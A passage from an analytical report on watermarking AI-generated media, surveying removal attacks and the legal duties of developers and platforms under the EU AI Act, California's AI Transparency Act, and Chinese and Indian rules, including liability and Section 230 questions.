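| UnMarker, images | No image model; no access to the detector | More than 700 seconds per image | Larger |
| Zhao and colleagues, images | A public image model | About a second per image | Some blurring and lost detail |
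| Zhang and colleagues, text | A judge of quality and a weak open model for the edits | Many small edits, with a check after each | Slight, but the meaning can change |

### What the defenders can do

Developers can combine metadata, a watermark and a stored fingerprint, so that someone who wants to hide a file's origin has to defeat all three. Young and colleagues recommend this, but expect the most capable attackers, such as states, to succeed.

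In August 2026 Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from its AI content while the invisible SynthID watermark stays, as Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*. That is reasonable for a designer who wants a clean picture, but viewers then depend on a platform or a checking tool to identify the content as AI-generated.

Keeping the detector private prevents attackers from using it to check whether they have removed a mark. Young and colleagues advise companies to use several watermarks or unique keys before opening a detector to the public, and to have a replacement algorithm ready in case someone works out the current one. Keeping the method secret also seems to help, since *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* notes that contestants who knew the method removed marks more successfully than those who did not. But Cao and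 colleagues needed neither the detector nor the key for their attack. Changing the key also doesn't protect files already in circulation, and fact-checkers can't use a private detector to examine a suspicious clip.

Removing a watermark may leave traces. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that an attacker who defeats the watermark detector still has to escape forensic analysis. Cao and colleagues propose a forensic test in which a generative model reconstructs the suspect picture and software measures how far the copy differs from it. Attacked pictures should differ more from their reconstructions than untouched ones do. A positive result would not identify the developer, but it would support an allegation that somebody tampered with the file. Investigators would still have to rule out innocent AI editing, which could plausibly leave similar traces.

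The best argument for watermarks is that most people who spread AI content don't try to remove them, like those who shared the fake Sora protest videos with the logo still on them. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks are useful for tracing unaltered copies and for making misuse less convenient. But a watermark can work on nearly all of a generator's output and still be missing from the clip that does the most damage. Counting the people who remove watermarks also understates the problem, because each removal carries over to every later copy. In the case of the false confession, one user ran the removal tool, and everyone who reposted the clip afterwards passed on a file with the watermark already removed.

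### What a law can ask of a watermark

California's AI Transparency Act requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Young and colleagues consider that kind of permanence infeasible, and the experiments on images support their view. Because of the feasibility clause, the Act does not require the impossible, but developers and regulators are left to argue about what is feasible. The EU's AI Act also limits its marking duty to what is technically feasible.

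A law could instead set requirements that a regulator can test. It could list the ordinary operations that a mark must survive, such as recompression, resizing, screenshots and moderate cropping, but it should not require a mark to survive every attacker. It could also set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate. Developers could be required to test their marks against published attacks, disclose the results, and replace a mark within a set time once an easy attack on it becomes public. The standard would need to be lower for text than for images, especially for short passages.

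Under rules like these, what a successful removal shows about the developer would depend on how the mark was removed. If a modest crop removes it, the developer probably chose or tested it badly, but removal by a new attack from a research laboratory is no evidence of carelessness. The hard cases lie between the two, where someone has packaged a known attack that runs in half a second. A user with bad intentions then needs hardly any determination, and the regulator should ask whether a sturdier mark was available and how long the developer had known about the attack. The developer can fairly reply that a different scheme may only have had a different weakness.

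A missing watermark does not show whether ordinary platform processing or something else removed it. If the developer kept a watermarked copy of the clip, it may be able to find out by putting that copy through the same processing as the platform and checking for the watermark again. If the watermark survives, something beyond ordinary handling removed it from the version in circulation.

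## Does the developer stay responsible once the mark is gone?

A developer that can prove somebody removed its watermark may still be responsible for having used a mark that was too weak. In the EU, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers, its term for developers, to mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-generated. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the limits of each type of content, the cost, and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

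The feasibility clause appears only in the sentence about quality. A regulator could therefore argue that the basic duty has no exception, and that a provider breaches it whenever one of its videos circulates without a detectable mark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) support a milder reading. Under them, a provider makes its output detectable by giving the people who may see it a means of detection, and its marks and detectors have to meet the quality requirements only "to the legally required degree". The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice of the EU, which has the final word. But the strict reading would make every provider liable for every successful attack and leave the feasibility clause with almost no effect.

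Article 50(2) requires only machine-readable marks. A visible logo is optional for the developer, so the user in the example did not change the developer's position under this Article by erasing it.

### Dates and fines

The marking duty in Article 50(2) applied to new systems from 2 August 2026 and to older ones from 2 December. The generators that reporters tested in 2025 and early 2026 belong to the older group. If the user made the false confession with one of them in October, the developer did not yet have a duty under that article to mark the clip.

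The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million risks at most €150,000. The authority setting the fine must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and whether the company acted negligently or on purpose.

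Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. The Commission's AI Office takes that role when one company makes both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, as OpenAI and Google usually do. A complaint from the woman in the example could lead to an investigation.

### How strong the mark has to be

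Under the guidelines, a marking solution is reliable if it accurately identifies AI content in normal conditions. It is robust if it still does so after the content is changed, including by "both common alterations and adversarial attacks". A developer therefore cannot defend itself merely by pointing out that someone removed the mark deliberately.

A solution counts as technically feasible only if engineers can build it with currently available technology, and a provider need not use one that nobody has yet developed or put on the market. The European Commission treats technical feasibility as an objective test that does not depend on a company's resources, so the same standard applies to a start-up with few engineers and a very large company.

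The other limit is the state of the art, which means the level of technical capability that the field accepts as good practice and does not necessarily include experimental research. A developer that adds its mark after generation could therefore argue that the sturdier designs in the *WARP* benchmark are still experimental, and a regulator would probably accept that for now.

This definition favours developers in the months after a new attack appears. Attackers can use a laboratory method as soon as somebody packages it as a free tool, but developers need not adopt a better watermark until the industry accepts it. Until then, a mark that anyone can remove may still be lawful. Providers must keep adapting their marks in a timely and proportionate way, but the guidelines set no specific deadline or acceptable failure rate. A watermark that Cao and colleagues broke in August 2026 probably did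 not become unlawful that month, but the developer's defence will be much weaker if it is still using the watermark unchanged in 2028.

Providers can also point to cost, but the guidelines' examples are narrow and would not cover a video generator sold to the public. Simple metadata can be enough for a car's navigation system if its output cannot leave the car. Internal technical documents may need no marks if the company keeps outsiders from using them. A game may leave out the marks on scenes it generates live and never records, if marking is not feasible and players know that AI made the scenes.

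### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's Code of Practice, published in June 2026, lists measures for meeting the general standard. Independent experts drafted it. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance.

Images, audio, video and formatted documents need both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text needs only the watermark, because it cannot carry metadata, and very short text needs neither. A developer may add a log or a fingerprint database, but may not rely on those alone. It may use a different technique, even a single one, if it can show the authorities that the result is at least as good. Using both metadata and a watermark is a big change for most of the market, since only one of the 50 image generators that Rijsbosch and colleagues surveyed had both.

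Signatories must offer a free way to check for their marks. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but never regulators, journalists, fact-checkers or researchers. On request, the tool must supply a digitally signed result that includes a hash of the file and the time of the check, which could help someone preparing a complaint. A developer that replaces its detector must ensure the new one recognises older marks. Developers may restrict detection of text watermarks to vetted experts, because the results are less reliable.

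The Code also describes forensic detection, which tries to recognise a system's output after somebody has stripped the marks. This measure would help most in the example, but it is optional. The drafters judged in June that the technology was not mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. So if the user removes both layers, the Code does not require a signatory to recognise the clip by other means.

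The robustness measure requires signatories to ensure that their solutions survive typical operations, including recompression, screenshots, cropping, printing and scanning, and filming a screen. For attacks, they must ensure that someone assesses how well the marks resist removal, regeneration and copying, using threats plausible for the type of content. Marks should keep working under attack as far as feasible, but the Code sets no passing threshold. Until the AI Office endorses common benchmarks, companies test against their own.

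Signatories must also take corrective action when a third party reports a substantiated shortcoming. The SynthID experiment by Cao and colleagues looks like such a report.

The Code requires signatories to forbid users to remove metadata, but this does not make them responsible for whether third parties comply. A company therefore does not breach the Code merely because a user ignored its terms. However, the clause concerns metadata, and the measure that contains it does not change the robustness requirement, so a company cannot rely on it to excuse a fragile watermark.

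Signing the Code has practical advantages, but it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Authorities will focus on whether a signatory has kept its commitments, and may reduce a fine if it has. A company that has not signed can expect more requests for information, and the guidelines suggest that it compare its measures with the Code and explain any gaps.

By 18 November 2026 the European Commission had listed 103 signatories to the Code's section for developers, up from 82 when Indicator counted in August. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Adobe, Amazon, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, TikTok and xAI were not on the list. Companies not on the list may still mark their output. The test images from Adobe and from xAI's Grok in *Drowning in AI Slop* both had an AI marker in the metadata. But the Code calls for two layers of marking, so a company that used only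 metadata would have to convince a regulator that it was enough.

### Is the developer in breach after a removal?

Suppose the developer in the example attached signed metadata and a watermark to the clip, offered a working detector, and tested the watermark against known attacks. The user then removed both marks with a free tool. Under the guidelines and the Code, the developer has probably complied, because the law requires a solution only as robust as current good practice allows, and good practice in 2026 does not include a watermark that nobody can remove.

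The developer would find it harder to defend itself if its mark failed under ordinary use. The Code lists cropping as a typical operation, and cropping defeated Meta's detector in more than half of the Reuters tests. Those tests came before the marking duty began, so they do not prove a breach. The same result in 2027 would be hard to defend unless the cropping had left almost nothing of the picture.

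A developer that relied only on metadata would also find it hard to avoid responsibility, because it knew, or should have known, that platforms routinely delete metadata. The user's removal of the metadata would hardly matter, since it was never likely to reach a viewer.

Disputes over a known but unrepaired weakness will depend largely on the developer's records.

Signatories must document how they comply and, on a reasoned request, give the authorities that documentation and access to their detectors. A developer has a good defence if it can produce dated tests, a note of each published attack, and its reasons for keeping or changing the watermark. Its defence is weak if it never checked whether the watermark still worked, even if no better one was available.

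### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download and run the model. The AI Act exempts much free and open-source software, but not from Article 50, so an image generator released under an open licence must still mark its output.

The European Commission treats a model on its own as a component, not an AI system, so a company that publishes only a model has no duty under Article 50(2), although the Commission encourages it to build marking in. The duty falls on whoever turns the model into a product. That company may rely on a watermark supplied with the model, but it must still be able to demonstrate compliance itself. A business that retrains someone else's system and offers it under its own name becomes the provider of the new version. These rules apply directly to the group that did worst in the survey by Rijsbosch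 and colleagues, apps built on other companies' models.

They do little about a person who runs a downloaded model at home. That person isn't offering a system to anyone, and the Act excludes private individuals from the duty to label deepfakes, even when they post them on social media. If the false confession came from a downloaded model with its watermarking code deleted, then probably nobody breached the Act's marking rules.

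### California's version

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Governor Newsom signed an amending bill, SB 1000, on 30 September, and it applied immediately. CalMatters (2026) publishes the enacted text.

Developers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not in text. It must give the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation or alteration, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The Act still requires the mark to be permanent or nearly so, but SB 1000 limits the whole duty to what is technically feasible. *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the bill's author, Senator Becker, as saying that some marking methods "aren't yet robust enough to withstand adversarial exploitation". A developer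 sued over an erased mark would probably quote that statement.

The Act originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 removed that threshold to reach people who download and modify open-source systems, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). Somebody who strips the marking code from an open model and offers the result to the public in California therefore has a developer's duties. A person who keeps the modified model private does not, because the Act covers only publicly accessible systems.

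SB 1000 also ended the duty to offer users a visible label, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. Supporters argued that visible labels are easy to fake. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy objected that they are still the quickest way for consumers to learn where content came from. The change makes viewers rely more on platforms and checking tools, which have often failed to show them the hidden signals.

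A developer must act when it discovers that a licensee has disabled marking in its system. The original text of the Act, reproduced in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act*, gave the developer 96 hours to revoke the licence. It now has 72 hours either to end the licensee's permission or to send a notice. A licensee that receives the notice has 96 hours to restore compliance or stop using the system, and to report which it did. If it does neither, the developer must inform the state's Attorney General. The Act doesn't require the developer to monitor its licensees, or to take comparable action when a user erases the mark from a single finished file.

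The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of violation counts separately. One continuing violation would cost $1,825,000 over a year, a small sum for a large AI company. The total could be far higher if courts also counted each unmarked file, but the text is unclear on this. Only the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can bring a case, so the woman in the example would have to persuade one of them to act. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), only one of the session's new AI and privacy bills, on chatbots used by children, lets the people harmed sue.

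### Missing and faulty detectors

Both laws require more than adding a mark. A watermark that nobody outside the company can read does not satisfy Article 50(2), and California requires a free detection tool that accepts an uploaded file or a link.

The 13 companies that Indicator and WITNESS checked in August 2026 all had traffic above California's original threshold. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, smaller image companies such as Midjourney, the avatar makers HeyGen and Synthesia, and the audio companies ElevenLabs and Suno. Seven of the 13 had no public detector, which Indicator described as an apparent breach of the law.

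In August this was mainly a problem under Californian law, since older systems had until December to comply with the EU's. Some of the seven may since have fixed it simply by sending users to another organisation's tool, which SB 1000 expressly allows if the tool can read the developer's marks and users can easily find it from the developer's own product. A missing detector is still a much easier case for a regulator than an erased watermark, because an official can establish the breach by looking for the tool, without having to decide what was technically feasible or who attacked the file.

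When a detector misses its own company's images, as most did in Indicator's 243 tests, it is harder to blame a user for a missing mark. If the tool fails on unaltered files, finding no mark in a suspicious clip is little evidence that anyone removed one.

### Could the victim sue over a weak watermark?

The woman lost her job, and neither law gives her compensation. She would have to rely on general liability law.

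In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a negligence claim requires a duty of care, careless conduct, and a resulting loss that the law compensates. The Code and the published attacks would help her show what a careful developer does. Establishing a duty would be harder, because courts are reluctant to hold one party liable for another's deliberate wrong. She could reply that removal was foreseeable because many tools exist for it. But she has a better complaint, unrelated to the watermark, that the developer let its system depict a real woman confessing to a crime.

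Negligence law also does not usually cover her kind of loss. It generally does not compensate a stranger for purely financial loss, and it leaves damage to reputation mostly to the law of defamation.

Causation may be the greatest obstacle. She would have to show that she would probably have kept her job if the watermark had been stronger. The stronger mark would have had to survive the removal tool, the platform to detect it and display a label, and the employer to notice and believe the label. Suppose, generously, that the mark had a 70% chance of surviving and the employer a 70% chance of noticing and believing the label. In Indicator's October 2025 audit, platforms labelled about a third of the AI posts, although nobody had tampered with the files. Multiplying the three figures gives about 16%, and a civil court in these countries normally requires more than 50%. Even if the other two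 steps were certain, the claim would fail because the platform had only a one-in-three chance of labelling the clip. Her case would be stronger if the employer had run the clip through the developer's detector and relied on its failure to find a mark.

German law offers another route, since a person who breaches a statute intended to protect others must compensate them. But Article 50(2) may not be intended to protect the woman in the picture. The European Commission describes its beneficiaries as people likely to be exposed to the content, together with groups such as journalists, researchers and rightsholders. That description fits the deceived employer better.

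The EU's new Product Liability Directive removes the need to prove carelessness. It covers software, including AI systems, but only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Generators already on sale by then fall under the older rules, and it is disputed whether those rules treat software as a product. A substantial later update might bring a generator under the new Directive.

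Under the new rules a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they must presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the damage suffered. A transparency rule such as Article 50(2) probably does not count as a safety requirement. However, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce a company's liability to the victim. If she could prove that the weak mark was a defect and a cause of the damage, the developer could not avoid liability by blaming the user who erased it.

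Most claims would still fail because the Directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health, but lost reputation, invaded privacy and purely financial loss do not qualify on their own. The woman could not claim for the lost job alone. If the episode had caused diagnosed depression, she could claim for the illness and the resulting losses, provided she could link the illness to the weak watermark and not just to the clip.

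### Where marking is no defence

The developer's position would be quite different if the clip had shown the woman naked. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers selling, supplying and using such systems, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for a marking breach (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

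A perfect watermark would not help the developer here. Under the guidelines, complying with Article 50 does not make a system or its output lawful, and a label should have no influence on whether a particular image is illegal. This makes sense because a mark works by correcting what viewers believe. It could help the woman in the false confession, who is harmed because people think the clip is real, but a fake nude can humiliate her even if every viewer knows it is fake.

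Regulators will have to decide how the ban applies to a general-purpose generator whose filters a user has evaded, because the wording quoted by Jarovsky is not limited to apps sold for undressing people. The question matters in practice, since users of Grok, the assistant on the platform X, generated thousands of nude images, some of minors, earlier in 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

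Reports from the first days of the ban describe political pressure but no enforcement case. AIAIAI.FYI's *EU ban on AI tools that make nonconsensual sexual deepfakes takes effect* (2026), a summary of a Courthouse News report, says that the Commission is pressing Apple, Google and Meta to explain what they are doing about such tools. The Brussels Times reported that 81 members of the European Parliament complained in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. The same gap could affect marking, because national authorities also enforce Article 50 wherever the AI Office is not in charge. A victim in one of those countries might have a valid complaint about a missing watermark but no national authority ready to handle it.

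## Must platforms keep the signals and act on them?

Even a developer that marks every file correctly depends on platforms to pass the marks on. Platforms often drop the marks, as the audits found, or keep them but tell viewers nothing. Whether that breaks the law varies widely between countries, and the table compares four sets of rules. The entry for India refers to a safe harbour, which protects a platform from liability for users' content if the platform meets set conditions.

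| | What the platform must do | What makes it liable | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Very large platforms must reduce systemic risks, and labelling deepfakes is one way to do it. No rule requires them to keep marks. | Inadequate measures overall. For a single post, knowing that it is illegal and leaving it up. | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| California, from 1 January 2027 | Detect standard provenance data, show it, and not strip it | For stripping, doing so knowingly. For failing to detect or show, no knowledge is needed. | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
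| China | Check the metadata of uploads and add one of three notices | Failing to check or label, whether or not the platform knew about the content | Set by other laws |
| India | Make users declare AI content, verify what they declare, and label it | Failing to take reasonable measures. Knowingly tolerating a breach always counts as a failure. | Loss of the safe harbour |

The rules also differ in which platforms they cover. The EU's duties on systemic risk apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. California's threshold is two million monthly users, and India's is five million registered users in India. China sets no minimum.

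### The European Union

The AI Act places its marking duty on developers and its labelling duty on deployers, and a platform that only carries other people's content is neither. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a platform has no liability under the Act. The Commission has "strongly encouraged" platforms to preserve marks and labels and help people detect AI content, but a platform that deletes the metadata from every upload does not breach the Act.

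A company loses this exemption when it does more than host. Meta owns Instagram and also runs an image generator, so it is a provider for the generator's output and has to make those images detectable. If Instagram's software deleted the only mark on them, a regulator could fairly refuse to accept the deletion as an excuse for Meta failing to meet that duty.

The guidelines expect businesses that post deepfakes to make sure viewers see the label at first exposure, for example through contract terms with whoever distributes the content. These businesses may use a platform's own labelling tool for this. A platform that loses the label could therefore put its advertisers in breach, and advertisers can complain more effectively than ordinary users.

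The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, addresses the problem indirectly. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to identify systemic risks, such as damage to elections or public debate, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings on realistic fakes of people, places or events as one possible measure. This provision is broader than the AI Act's labelling rule because it covers fakes made with any tool. But the markings are optional, so a platform could defend not having them if its other measures worked.

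According to the guidelines, machine-readable marks can help very large platforms find and label AI content. The Commission could therefore argue that a platform that strips the marks discards readily available evidence about a risk it has to manage. It would still have to show that the platform's measures were inadequate as a whole. The platform could reply that it uses its own AI detectors or asks users to declare AI content. Audit results would then be important evidence. A platform that labelled 14% of test posts, as Instagram did in March 2026, would struggle to argue that its alternative is effective.

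The Commission does not seem to have fined any platform over lost or missing AI labels. Its recent cases have mostly concerned other subjects. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), an article for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, concentrates on children's safety and addictive design. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (European Commission) concerns recommendations that draw users into "rabbit holes". The closest precedent is probably the €120 million fine on X in December 2025, which the Commission imposed partly because X's blue checkmark misled users about which accounts it had verified. That case shows that a misleading signal can breach the DSA, but it did not concern a missing one.

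The DSA would do little for the woman in the example. One false clip of a private person is hardly a systemic risk. She could report the clip as defamatory, and a platform that knowingly leaves up an illegal post can lose its protection from liability, but this does not depend on any mark. Article 54 also lets users of a service claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of the DSA. If she had an account, she could try to sue over inadequate labelling, but she would face the same problem of causation as in a claim against the developer.

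### California from January 2027

California directly regulates the removal of marks showing where content came from. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) extended the state's AI Transparency Act to platforms from 1 January 2027. In September 2026, the state amended these rules through SB 1000, which redefined which data the rules cover, and AB 2713, which rewrote the platforms' duties.

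The rules cover social media, file-sharing and search services, and messaging services that let a user send content to more than 100 people at once. Under the text of AB 2713 that CalMatters (2026) publishes, a platform must detect whether provenance data accompanies the content it distributes. It must clearly show users whether such data exists, whether there is a digital signature, and which AI system or camera the data identifies. Users must also be able to inspect the data on the platform, through a link to another site, or by downloading it.

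As far as the technology allows, a platform must also not "knowingly strip any system provenance data" or any digital signature from files that users upload, share or download. The reference to downloads is new and addresses the problem in the Post's Sora test, where a platform could label a video on its own site but still let users download a file with no metadata.

#### Which signals count

SB 1000, in the text published by CalMatters, defines provenance data as information about a file's origin and edits in a format that complies with, or can work with, widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. The ban on stripping covers "system" provenance data, which must also either describe the device, system or service that made the content or relate to the content's authenticity. It must not be reasonably traceable to a particular user. The next table applies these definitions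 to common signals.

| Signal | Likely position |
|---|---|
| C2PA manifest naming an AI system | Covered |
| IPTC's unsigned metadata tag | Probably covered, since IPTC is a standards body |
| Watermark that leads to a C2PA manifest stored online | Probably covered, because the manifest is "associated with" the content |
| Proprietary watermark with no link to a standard | Probably not covered |
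| Visible logo | Not covered |

The third row depends on AB 2713. The 2025 version of the law only required platforms to look for data "embedded into or attached to" content, and AB 2713 added data "otherwise associated with" it. A platform that ignores a readable link to a stored manifest could therefore be in breach, at least if the link follows a recognised standard.

A weakness remains in the fourth row. The Act protects metadata, the signal that platforms destroy most easily, but a platform may ignore a proprietary watermark, which usually survives the upload. Senator Becker, who authored SB 1000, raised a version of this problem in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill. Platforms had to read only standard formats, while developers could mark their content in any format, so some marks would never reach users. SB 1000 now requires developers'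 hidden marks to comply with, or work with, industry standards too.

#### What "knowingly" and "feasible" mean

A platform might argue that its software drops metadata automatically and that nobody knew a particular file had any. The duty to detect provenance data weakens this defence. A platform that checks uploads will know which files had a manifest, and one that doesn't check will probably breach that duty. The platform could reply that it has to check only the content it "distributes", which is the processed copy without the manifest. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would leave the ban on stripping with almost no effect.

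The technical feasibility qualification helps platforms more, but it helps less with metadata than with watermarks, because a platform can write a new manifest or link to a stored copy of the original. The Act does not state whether a linked manifest counts as stripped, but the words "otherwise associated with" suggest that it does not.

These limits were a concession to platforms. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a draft from May 2025 describes a ban on stripping the signals, with no mention of knowledge or feasibility. That draft also covered web browsers and advertising networks, which the final law leaves out.

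Platforms face the same $5,000 penalty as developers, and the total again depends on whether courts count each file as a violation. If they do, a platform that stripped a million marked files would owe $5 billion. A platform that loses must also pay the legal fees of the public lawyers who sued it.

From January 2027, AB 853 also bars websites that host AI models for download from knowingly offering a system that fails to add the required hidden marks. This could affect Hugging Face, where Rijsbosch and colleagues found marks in the output of only two of ten systems. Camera and phone makers must, where feasible, add provenance data to recordings by default on devices first produced for sale from 2028. If enough recordings carried this data, its absence from a file would become a reason to question where the file came from.

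None of this would have helped the woman in the example, even if the user had posted the clip in 2027. The user removed every signal before the upload, so the platform had nothing to detect or strip. If the user had left the manifest in place, the platform would have had to tell viewers that an AI system made the clip. California's rules therefore work best against careless users and platforms that strip signals when they process uploads.

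### Can Section 230 defeat a claim over stripped labels?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. It also overrides inconsistent state laws. In the federal Ninth Circuit, which includes California, a claim generally fails if the defendant is an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and another person provided the information.

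A defamation claim against the platform for carrying the false confession would fail this test. The woman might instead sue over the removal of the label. If the platform's software, and not the user as in the example, had deleted the manifest, she could argue that she was suing over something the platform itself did, and that it could have kept the manifest without reviewing or removing any posts. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), where it allowed parents to sue over a speed filter that Snap had designed.

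The platform would reply that reformatting is an ordinary part of publishing and that the harm came from the user's clip. A Ninth Circuit case, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), helps both sides. The court said that a website keeps its protection when it trims a post for length, but loses it if it removes the word "not" from a sentence denying a theft, which makes an innocent message libelous. Deleting "made by AI" from a fake confession has a similar effect. But the court's example involved an intentional edit to text that readers could see, while a C2PA manifest is invisible unless the platform displays it. The comparison is stronger if the platform removed a notice that viewers would have seen.

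A claim that the platform should have added a label is weaker than a claim that it deleted one, because deciding what to show next to a user's post looks more like publishing. Either claim also requires that the platform owed the woman a legal duty. The AI Transparency Act gives her no right to sue, and a negligence claim is as hard to make against the platform as it was against the developer.

The platform might also be liable for breaking its public promises. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the Ninth Circuit allowed users to sue an anonymous messaging app that had promised to unmask bullies but had not, though it rejected their claims that the app's design was defective. TikTok and LinkedIn have said that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, and a platform that broke such a promise could face a misrepresentation claim. The woman would usually have to show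 that someone relied on the promise, though a state attorney general bringing a consumer protection case might not have to.

#### The fight over California's election deepfake law

In August 2025, the Eastern District of California held that Section 230 overrides AB 2655, a California law that required large platforms to remove or label certain deceptive content about elections (*Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655*, 2025). Courthouse News reported that Judge Mendez relied only on that ground, did not decide the free speech arguments, and limited the ruling to X and the video platform Rumble. California appealed. X's law firm, Cahill (2026), filed its answer in March 2026 and counted eleven outside briefs supporting the challengers.

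NetChoice, a technology trade association, argued in its *Amicus Brief in Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026) that Section 230 overrides duties to remove and label categories of political speech. X Corp. (2026) also relied on a separate part of the statute that protects services for giving people the technical means to restrict access to material.

The platform rules in AB 853 are easier to defend than those in AB 2655, which made a platform judge whether a post was deceptive and sometimes take it down. AB 853 requires a platform to pass on information already in a file, whatever the post is about, without removing any posts. The ban on stripping that information is legally safer than the duty to display it, because the ban concerns how the company handles data and does not require it to add anything to a user's post. AB 853 also provides that if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives.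 Judge Mendez found that no part of AB 2655 could survive on its own.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026) held that Meta could not immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to apply Section 230. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* explains that the court treated Section 230 as a defence to liability that does not prevent a lawsuit. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that small and large services alike will have to fight long and expensive cases. For someone suing over a stripped label, the ruling makes a settlement more likely if the claim survives the first stage, but it does not strengthen the claim itself.

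### China

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have applied since 1 September 2025. Developers must put a hidden label in the file's metadata and, for many kinds of output, a visible one as well. Platforms have to check uploads for the hidden label. Article 6 then sets out what they must tell viewers:

- if the metadata identifies the content as AI-made, that it is AI-generated;
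- if there is no hidden label but the user declares the content to be AI-made, that it may be AI-generated;
- if there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of generation, that it is suspected of being AI-generated.

In each case the platform also writes its own name or code and a content number into the metadata, so a file can leave a Chinese platform with more information about its history than it had on arrival. This record does not need a signature like the one in a C2PA manifest, so it is easier to alter.

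The platform's duty does not depend on what it knew about a post, so a platform that never reads the metadata cannot use not knowing about the label as an excuse. The Measures contain no fines of their own and leave penalties to existing laws. A victim can use the Civil Code, which makes a platform jointly liable if it knew or should have known that a user was violating someone's rights and failed to act. If the victim is a woman shown in a clip, a hidden label would help her only in part, because it shows that the clip is AI-made, not that it is false or that she objected.

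In the example, the metadata check would find nothing, and the user would not have declared the clip. The outcome would depend on whether the platform noticed traces of generation, such as a blurred patch where the logo had been. The Measures set no minimum detection rate, so a failure to notice these traces is hard to punish.

They also set no maximum for false alarms. Suppose that 10% of uploaded videos are AI-made, and that a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of genuine ones. Out of 100 uploads, it would flag on average nine AI videos and 4.5 genuine ones, so a third of the "suspected" notices would be wrong. The word "suspected" conveys that uncertainty, but viewers might ignore it.

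### India

India amended its Information Technology Rules in February 2026. The amendments cover realistic audio, images and video that a viewer is likely to mistake for a real person or event, but exclude routine editing. Before a large social media platform publishes a user's content, it must ask the user whether the content is AI-made. It must then use reasonable technical measures to check the answer, and add a prominent label if either the answer or the check shows that the content is AI-made.

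The rules also require services that enable people to create or share such content to label it and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. These services may not enable anyone to remove or suppress the label or the metadata. The wording seems broad enough to cover a platform whose own software deletes the metadata, although the drafters may mainly have had creation tools in mind.

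A platform that breaks the rules can lose its safe harbour under section 79 of the Information Technology Act. If it knowingly permits or promotes unlabelled AI content, or knowingly fails to act on it, the rules treat it as having failed in its duties. It can also fail without such knowledge if its checks were unreasonable. Losing the safe harbour removes a defence, but the person suing still has to prove a wrong such as defamation.

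This is the most promising of the four systems for the woman in the example. The user would have to answer the question about AI and would presumably lie, but the platform could not simply accept the answer. If the platform had no working detector, she could argue that it had lost its safe harbour and should be held responsible for the clip as a publisher. If a good detector had missed the clip, the platform would probably keep its safe harbour. She would therefore need evidence about the platform's internal checks, which would be hard for an outsider to get.

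### What platforms object to

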